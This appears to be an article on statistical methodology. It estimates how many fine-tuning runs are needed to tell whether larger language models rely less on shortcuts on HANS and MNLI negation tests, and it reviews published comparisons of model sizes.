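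The experiment also confirms the step in the derivation where averaging *n* runs divides the standard error by √n. In event detection, 95% of the differences between two single runs were below 4.32 points. For averages of 5, 10 and 20 runs, the figures were 1.93, 1.39 and 0.97, almost exactly 4.32 divided by √5, √10 and √20.

Reimers and Gurevych recommend at least six runs because six is the smallest number with which the Wilcoxon signed-rank test can give a significant result at the 0.05 level. The test uses only the order of the differences between matched runs, so even a method that wins every time gets a p-value of 0.0625 with five pairs and 0.031 with six. Six runs can still be too few to detect a real difference. On the lexical-overlap subset, six runs per model have 80% power only if the true gap is at least about 20 points.

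No fixed number of seeds suits every comparison. Five or ten runs are enough for BERT's gain on HANS but far too few for a 5-point difference on the subset. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* reports that the number of seeds needed changed by more than a factor of two between two amounts of training data, and concludes that each setting needs its own estimate.

### Where the rule gives too few runs

The formula assumes that the researcher knows both standard deviations, that the scores follow a bell curve, and that the study makes a single comparison. Each assumption usually fails in a way that makes the formula underestimate the number of runs needed.

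A test that estimates the standard deviations from the same runs uses the t distribution, whose threshold is higher than 1.96 when there are few runs. This adds about one run per model when the two deviations are similar and about two when one is much larger than the other. The negation comparisons then need 7 runs per model instead of 6 for RoBERTa, and 10 instead of 8 for XLNet. Knopov and Shvai found their formula unreliable below five runs per method, and they raise any smaller result to five. Their formula is for a different test, described below, but estimating a spread from two or three runs is just as difficult here.

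When a standard deviation is estimated from ten runs, the true value is probably between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so it could be half what the formula gives or more than three times as large. For XLNet on the negation test, the formula gives eight runs, but the number needed could be anywhere from 4 to about 26.

Knopov and Shvai tested this on 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in the seed. They estimated the standard deviation from a pilot of five runs per method, used it in their formula to choose the number of runs, and then drew new runs. Two thirds of the pilots led to an experiment that was too small, and the full procedure succeeded 66% of the time instead of the intended 80%. Using the upper 80% confidence bound of the pilot's variance brought the success rate back to 80% but required more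 runs. With a ten-run estimate, the same precaution multiplies the number of runs by about 1.7, which raises XLNet's eight runs on the negation test to 14.

The image classifiers had a long tail of unusually poor runs. A pilot of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5%, so it tends to underestimate the spread. The shape of the distribution mattered less once the number of runs was right. With 12 runs per method, the formula predicted a success rate of 83%, and the observed rate was 79%.

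The Greek runs, with two scores near 76 and one at 68.7, may also come from two groups, as the BERT runs on the lexical-overlap subset appear to, which would make a difference in means ambiguous. Reimers and Gurevych point out that for skewed distributions one method can have the better mean while the other has the better median, and they suggest the Mann-Whitney test, which doesn't assume a bell curve. A simulation handles any shape. Card and colleagues describe a general version that works as follows:

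1. Choose a distribution of scores for each model, including the gap that the study should be able to detect.
2. Draw *n* scores for each model and run the planned significance test on them.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often the test finds a significant gap in the right direction.

That share is the power. For BERT-base, a researcher could draw the scores from the 100 published runs instead of assuming a distribution.

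A study that compares two models on all five subcases of the lexical-overlap subset has up to a 23% chance of at least one false alarm if the subcases are independent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With five tests, the constant in the rule rises from 7.85 to 11.7, and the runs needed per model rise from 23 to 34. Eight of the nine comparisons in the table of base and large models are significant with ten runs per model, but XLNet's gain on negation loses significance after a correction for nine tests. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a less strict method, which controls the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. It also pools the seed variation of five models to estimate it more reliably. Pooling would be a mistake for base and large models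 on the negation test, because their standard deviations across seeds differ severalfold.

The best of five runs scores, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which is 14 points on the lexical-overlap subset. If a study reports the best of five seeds for its larger model and a single run for its smaller one, the larger model will seem 14 points better, on average, even when the two are equal. Picking the seed by MNLI accuracy adds little of this bias, because MNLI accuracy hardly predicts the challenge score, but the study is then effectively reporting one random run.

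All of these counts apply to particular published checkpoints, since extra fine-tuning runs cannot remove the variation between pretraining seeds.

### When the gap is not significant

Finding no significant difference does not show that the two models are equal. With five runs per model, a study will miss a 10-point gap on the lexical-overlap subset about four times out of five. To support a claim of equality, Knopov and Shvai use an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, the largest difference that doesn't matter, and claims equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within that margin.

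A similar earlier experiment prompted their work. It compared two training methods for an image model, with two runs per method and an equivalence margin of 0.01, and the methods scored within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. They calculated that this design had about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence even if the methods were identical, and that 80% power would have required 12 runs per method.

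This method suits RoBERTa on the word-overlap test, where the gap between the large and base models is −0.28 points, with a 90% interval from −1.4 to 0.8. Ten runs per model are therefore enough to support the claim that the two sizes differ by less than 2 points, but not that they differ by less than 1. The equivalence version of the rule replaces 7.85 with 8.56 and the gap with the margin. For a 1-point margin, it gives 34 runs per model if the true gap is exactly zero. On the lexical-overlap subset, a 5-point margin would take 99 runs per model.

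### What to report

A reader can check a comparison between model sizes only if the study publishes the numbers that the rule needs. Averages alone don't provide them, and neither does a standard deviation for just one of the models. A study should give:

- the score of every run on each subset, with the number of runs started and the reason for leaving any out
- the mean and standard deviation for each model separately, since the larger one may vary more
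- the gap with its confidence interval, such as "2.6 points, 95% interval 1.1 to 4.1" for RoBERTa on the negation test
- the smallest gap that the study had 80% power to detect, calculated from a value chosen before the runs
- how it chose the checkpoint within each run, and on which data
- how many pretrained checkpoints of each size it used

A study with only one run per model can compare the gap between its models with 2.77 times a published standard deviation for the same model, training data and test. Scores on the lexical-overlap subset vary so much between seeds that a single-run gap would have to exceed 33 points, about two thirds of the distance between the worst and best of the 100 BERT runs.

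## Published claims about model size and the runs behind them

Several studies report that larger pretrained models rely less on shortcuts than smaller ones. Most of these studies ran each model three to six times, which is enough to establish the largest gaps but not gaps of a few points.

### Six comparisons of model size

Three of the studies used HANS. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, 2020) fine-tuned the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa for 20 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best MNLI accuracy. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (*Generalization in NLI*, 2021) compared six sizes of BERT and two each of RoBERTa and ALBERT, training every model both with the standard Hugging Face program and with their own. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models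 and Longer Training*, 2022) used only the lexical-overlap part of HANS and tested each model after one and six epochs.

Two studies looked at negation in MNLI. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) grouped the pairs by label and by whether the hypothesis contains one of the four negation words that Gururangan and colleagues linked to contradiction. They measured the error on the worst group, the rare entailed pairs with such a word. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) also reports worst-group accuracy on MNLI.

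In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained five sizes of BERT ten times each and fine-tuned every copy five times. This is the most thorough experiment on seeds, but it did not include a challenge set.

| Study | Models | Training on MNLI | Test | Runs per model | Spread reported | Claim or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa: base, large | 20 epochs | All of HANS | 5 | Standard deviation | Larger models and more pretraining data add 5 to 10 points |
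| Bhargava and colleagues | BERT: tiny to large; RoBERTa, ALBERT: base, large | 4 epochs in their own program | All of HANS | 3 to 16 | Standard deviation | Large versions generalize consistently better than base ones |
| Bandel and colleagues | BERT: tiny to large; RoBERTa: base, large | 1 or 6 epochs | HANS, lexical overlap | 6 | None (medians only) | Larger models are much less prone to the overlap heuristic |
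| Pham and colleagues | BERT: several widths and depths | 20 epochs | Worst group (negation) | Repeated on reshuffled data | 95% error bars, in graphs | Larger pretrained models consistently do better |
| *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* | BERT, DeBERTa: base, large | Standard fine-tuning | Worst group (negation) | One figure per model | None | BERT-base 66.1%, BERT-large 70.6% |
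| Zhong and colleagues | BERT: mini to large | Standard fine-tuning | Ordinary MNLI data | 50 | Standard deviation, disagreement rate | Larger models are not better on every example |

A claim that larger models rely less on a shortcut can mean that their average run relies on it less, that their runs vary less, or that size itself causes the improvement. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

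### Gaps on the whole of HANS

The intervals below come from the published means and standard deviations and allow for the small, unequal numbers of runs, which stand in brackets.

| Study | Family | Base | Large | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | BERT | 62.5 ± 3.4 (5) | 71.4 ± 0.6 (5) | 8.9 | 4.7 to 13.1 |
| Tu and colleagues | RoBERTa | 74.1 ± 0.9 (5) | 77.1 ± 1.6 (5) | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 |
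| Bhargava and colleagues, standard program | BERT | 54.0 ± 0.8 (3) | 72.0 ± 2.0 (3) | 18.1 | 13.8 to 22.3 |
| Bhargava and colleagues, standard program | RoBERTa | 73.1 ± 1.1 (3) | 80.0 ± 0.6 (3) | 6.8 | 4.5 to 9.2 |
| Bhargava and colleagues, standard program | ALBERT | 66.6 ± 0.8 (3) | 70.6 ± 2.9 (3) | 4.0 | −2.6 to 10.7 |
| Bhargava and colleagues, own program | BERT | 69 ± 4 (16) | 77.8 ± 2.4 (3) | 8.8 | 4.2 to 13.4 |
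| Bhargava and colleagues, own program | RoBERTa | 77.7 ± 1.7 (10) | 82.1 ± 1.0 (3) | 4.4 | 2.4 to 6.3 |
| Bhargava and colleagues, own program | ALBERT | 69.2 ± 2.2 (4) | 70.5 ± 1.6 (4) | 1.3 | −2.1 to 4.7 |

In all three comparisons, the advantage of BERT-large over BERT-base is larger than seeds alone could produce, and it agrees with the 10 points that Zhou and colleagues measured with ten seeds. RoBERTa-large has a real but smaller advantage over RoBERTa-base. Tu and colleagues measured it at 3 points, below the 5 to 10 points they give for larger models and more pretraining data together. They could detect this gap only because they ran five seeds, since two single runs would have had to differ by about 3.6 points to stand out from seed variation.

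Bhargava and colleagues include ALBERT among the families whose large version is consistently better, but this claim isn't well supported because seed variation could explain both gaps between ALBERT's large and smaller versions.

Tu and colleagues report two standard deviations for the same BERT-base result, 3.4 in one table and 0.2 in another. The larger figure is probably correct. The standard deviations for the three parts of HANS are 4.9, 4.8 and 1.2 points, which would give about 2.3 for the average if the parts varied independently and 3.6 if they rose and fell together. A value of 0.2 would require the variations in the three parts to cancel almost perfectly. The gap between the two BERT sizes is significant with either figure.

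The training program can matter more than the size of the model. BERT-base scored 54% on HANS with the standard program and 69% with the one Bhargava and colleagues wrote. That 15-point difference is larger than five of the six gaps between base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa in the table. Bhargava and colleagues also note that published HANS scores for ordinary fine-tuned BERT-base range from 50.0% to 62.5%. Comparing a base-model score from one paper with a large-model score from another can therefore make the effect of size look much bigger or smaller than it is. For example, the BERT-base of Bhargava and colleagues is only 2.4 points behind the BERT-large of Tu and colleagues.

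Extra parameters barely help below the base size. The four smallest BERT models, with 4 to 42 million parameters, all scored between 50% and 52.3%, about what a model gets by always answering "entailment". The 11-million-parameter model scored slightly higher than the 29-million-parameter model with both programs. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that larger models generalize better only past a certain threshold.

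Some of their other comparisons have just one run per model. In one, which trained only small added layers (adapters) and left the pretrained weights unchanged, BERT-large beat BERT-base by 6.2 points and RoBERTa-large beat RoBERTa-base by 18.7. If adapters vary across seeds as much as ordinary fine-tuning, two single BERT runs would have to differ by about 4 points before seed variation became an unlikely explanation, judging by the standard program's spread, or 9 points, judging by the other program's. The BERT gap is therefore uncertain, while the RoBERTa gap is probably real.

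### Lexical overlap and negation

Bandel and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the overlap heuristic, because they separate the pairs it labels correctly from those it labels wrongly. They took the median of six runs because fine-tuning results vary, but they didn't publish the variation. They also trained three of the six seeds with one learning rate and three with another.

Their heuristic score is accuracy on the entailed pairs minus accuracy on the non-entailed pairs, so a higher score means more reliance on overlap.

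| Model and training | Base: entailed / non-entailed | Large: entailed / non-entailed | Heuristic score, base | Heuristic score, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 1 epoch | 97.3 / 3.6 | 91.1 / 27.6 | 93.7 | 63.5 |
| BERT, 6 epochs | 62.0 / 43.5 | 82.6 / 68.0 | 18.5 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa, 1 epoch | 99.4 / 9.7 | 99.8 / 81.4 | 89.7 | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa, 6 epochs | 98.0 / 76.8 | 99.6 / 92.4 | 21.2 | 4.2 |

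The 100 BERT-base runs of McCoy and colleagues had a standard deviation of 12 points on the non-entailed pairs. If runs of both sizes varied that much, the medians of six runs would have to differ by about 15 points to stand out. BERT-large leads BERT-base by 24 points after one epoch and 24.5 after six, which would be convincing even if BERT-large's standard deviation were 20 points. RoBERTa-large's lead of 72 points after one epoch is far larger than the seed could plausibly produce. Its lead of 15.6 points after six epochs is borderline. That lead is probably real, because RoBERTa's scores on HANS as a whole vary less than BERT's, but no standard deviation was published that would settle the question.

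Accuracy on each half is a better basis for comparing model sizes than the heuristic score, which can be misleading when a model is inaccurate. Random guessing would score 0, the same as a perfect model. After six epochs, BERT-base averages only 53% on the two halves, barely better than guessing, so its heuristic score of 18.5 looks almost as good as BERT-large's 14.6, even though BERT-large is more than 20 points more accurate on each half. The heuristic score also doesn't improve steadily with size. After the same number of epochs, the mini version of BERT, with 11 million parameters, scores 28.4, while the medium version, with 41 million, scores a worse 37.1.

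The claim that larger models do consistently better across tasks is also too broad. In paraphrase detection, the larger model had a worse heuristic score in two of four comparisons, by about 3 points each. Tu and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large scored 39.5% (standard deviation 4.8 points) on a paraphrase challenge set and RoBERTa-base scored 42.6% (standard deviation 1.9 points). Gaps this small relative to the spread don't show that either size is better.

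The evidence for negation is weaker than for HANS. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* reports a 4.5-point advantage for BERT-large but no standard deviation for the comparison. A gap of that size would stand out between two single runs only if the standard deviation were below about 1.6 points. Pham and colleagues found that worst-group error fell steadily as pretrained BERT models became larger. They averaged each model's error over the last 10 epochs, which smooths out fluctuations late in training. Their error bars come from reshuffling the training, validation and test data, so they reflect the choice of data as well as any effect of the seed. Because they published the BERT results only as graphs, readers can't calculate how many runs it would take to detect the smaller gaps.

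### Whether larger models vary less

Tu et al., Bhargava et al. and Zhou et al. together published standard deviations on HANS for eleven pairs of base and large models. The large model's standard deviation is smaller in six pairs and larger in five. Bhargava et al.'s two programs give opposite results for BERT. From base to large, the standard deviation rises from 0.8 to 2.0 points in one program and falls from 4 to 2.4 in the other. With three runs per model, one standard deviation must be more than six times the other for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

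The smallest models are the most consistent because, like ESIM, they fail in every run. Three runs of BERT-tiny each scored exactly 50%. The spread between runs therefore seems to depend on how well a model has learned to handle a test, so a larger model could vary more or less than a smaller one. This is an inference from the pattern of scores, since no study has measured the spread across enough model sizes and runs to confirm it.

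Zhong and colleagues did find a trend with model size, but they measured it on ordinary MNLI data. The table shows how often two models of the same size gave different answers.

| BERT size | Same pretraining, different fine-tuning seed | Different pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 7.2% | 10.7% | 0.2 points |
| Small | 7.2% | 10.7% | 0.3 points |
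| Medium | 8.0% | 10.7% | 0.3 points |
| Base | 8.5% | 10.6% | 0.2 points |
| Large | 8.6% | 10.1% | 0.2 points |

Large models are about 10 points more accurate than mini ones, but their answers change more often when only the fine-tuning seed changes. Pretraining accounts for about a third of the total disagreement for the mini model ((10.7 − 7.2) ÷ 10.7), but only 15% for the large one. That share also depends on the setup, since at the base size it was 35% for the MultiBERTs and is 20% for these models. The changed answers cancel out almost completely in overall accuracy, so these figures don't show whether scores on a challenge set would vary more for larger models.

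With 50 runs per size, Zhong and colleagues could also test whether the average hides examples on which larger models do worse. For each MNLI pair, they calculated the share of runs that labelled it correctly at each size. Some differences would favor the smaller model by chance, so they also compared two mixed groups, each containing half of the small models and half of the large ones, where any difference can only be noise. After subtracting this noise, they estimated that BERT-large is less accurate than BERT-mini on at least 4% of the pairs, and less accurate than BERT-base on at least 1.2%. Some of those pairs have doubtful or wrong labels, but others are labelled correctly, so a larger model can have a higher average and still do worse on some kinds of sentences.

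### Separating size from pretraining and training length

BERT-large has nearly three times as many parameters as RoBERTa-base, but the two perform about equally on HANS. They scored 72.0% and 73.1%, respectively, with Bhargava and colleagues' standard program, and 77.8% and 77.7% with the program they wrote themselves. Zhou and colleagues found 72.4% and 72.5%, and Tu and colleagues found RoBERTa-base 2.7 points ahead. RoBERTa's longer pretraining on about ten times as much text therefore improves HANS accuracy about as much as tripling BERT's size, so comparing models from different families can't isolate the effect of size.

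Comparing models by parameter count can also be misleading. ALBERT-base has only 11 million parameters, about as many as BERT-mini, but scored 66.6% on HANS while BERT-mini scored 51%. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so it does far more computation per parameter. Even within the BERT series, one team pretrained the four smallest models that Bhargava and colleagues tested and another pretrained the base and large ones. Tu and colleagues also trained their large models in batches of 16 pairs and their base models in batches of 32.

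Training length also complicates comparisons, because a fixed number of epochs may stop two models at different stages of learning. Tu and colleagues found that BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. They attribute the delay to the few training pairs that contradict the overlap rule, which the model took more than 15 epochs to fit almost perfectly, much longer than the rest of the data. When they removed the non-entailed pairs with the most word overlap, accuracy on HANS fell sharply for every model, and most pretrained models fell to near chance. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop.

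In the experiment by Bandel and colleagues, training BERT-base for six epochs instead of one raised its median accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs by 40 points, compared with 24 points from using BERT-large. BERT-large's lead was about as large after six epochs as after one, so it was not merely learning faster over that period. However, BERT-base's accuracy on the entailed pairs fell from 97% to 62%, so part of its improvement came from answering "entailment" less often in general.

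Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models are already better at learning from rare examples before fine-tuning. To test this, they collected 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles and sorted them by the probability that three GPT-2 language models assigned to them. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the words of a sentence better. On the most probable fifth of the sentences, perplexity was 2.5 for BERT-base and 2.4 for BERT-large. On the least probable fifth, it fell from 11.2 for BERT-base to 9.5 for BERT-large, and from 14.1 for RoBERTa-base to 9.4 for RoBERTa-large. These results are consistent with their explanation but don't show that better predictions of unusual sentences cause better results on HANS.

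Pham and colleagues found that larger BERT models did better on the negation group when pretrained, but that size had a negligible effect on models trained from scratch. This is another sign that the effect of size depends on pretraining. The pretrained models came in matched series of widths and depths, so comparing them is closer to a test of size alone than comparing BERT with RoBERTa.

Zhong and colleagues used the cleanest design, pretraining ten models of each size with the same recipe for all sizes. The HANS comparisons above are all limited to one checkpoint per size. Because the team released its models, other researchers could fine-tune them and test them on HANS to separate the effect of size from that of one particular pretraining.

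### Newer models on other tasks

Recent studies of fine-tuned generative models provide some evidence on seeds, though not on NLI. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B with five seeds on two collections of harmless instructions and measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four epochs, this share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

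That range is wide but harder to interpret than the spread on HANS. If the answers to the 440 requests varied independently, the standard deviation could be as high as 0.02, and five runs would cover a range of 0.09 about 1% of the time. This was the widest range among about 40 settings, so chance changes in single answers could explain it. On average, Llama models were more harmful when they generated answers with more randomness, but the ranges overlapped so much that a study with one seed could have found the opposite. The two models come from different developers, so the experiment can't show how the spread depends on size.

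Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) compare model sizes in *Beyond Accuracy*. They fine-tuned five vision-language models to read the payee, amount, date and bank from images of checks.

| Model | Parameters | F1 score, mean of three seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-256M | 256 million | 0.719 | 0.011 |
| SmolVLM-500M | 500 million | 0.832 | 0.008 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 2.2 billion | 0.903 | 0.002 |
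| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3 billion | 0.983 | 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 billion | 0.985 | 0.002 |

They conclude that models with fewer than a billion parameters are noticeably more sensitive to the seed. But each seed also drew a new division of the data into training and test sets, so the measured variation includes the effect of testing on different checks. With about 3,000 fields in each test set, that effect alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.008 for a model that gets 72% of fields right and 0.002 for one that gets 98% right. These are close to the measured standard deviations, so the smaller models may vary more mainly because they make more mistakes. The team also retrained all the weights of the SmolVLM models but used LoRA for the Qwen models.

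Patel and colleagues also use their repeated runs soundly, treating the 0.002 difference between the 3-billion and 7-billion models as noise rather than claiming that one is better.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the subject of shortcuts. It compares Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters after training on data with deliberately planted misleading cues. On one instruction-following task with the cue ratio at 90%, the ranking depends on the training method:

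| Training method | 3 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 0.338 | 0.334 | 0.314 |
| KTO, which learns from answers rated good or bad | 0.450 | 0.330 | 0.416 |
| DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers | 0.358 | 0.372 | 0.382 |

The 70-billion-parameter model is best with DPO and worst with SFT, but the gaps are only 2.4 points and the figures have no reported spread. On another task, at a ratio of 10%, the smallest model scored 0.340 with DPO, while the other two scored 0.013 or less. That gap might reflect size, or it might come from a single run that happened to reach a solution the others did not. Repeated runs would distinguish these explanations.

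None of these three studies tested its models on HANS or the negation test, so they provide no standard deviation for planning a comparison of newer models on those tests.

The spreads in this section also don't apply to a model used only by prompting, because there is no fine-tuning seed to vary. Its scores can still change with the wording of the prompt and with random choices during generation. When Fraser and colleagues tested the same unmodified model five times with random generation, its harmfulness score varied between tests, though generally less than a fine-tuned model's did. Researchers comparing prompted models of different sizes therefore need to repeat the evaluation and vary the prompts, and the number of repetitions depends on how much the scores vary.
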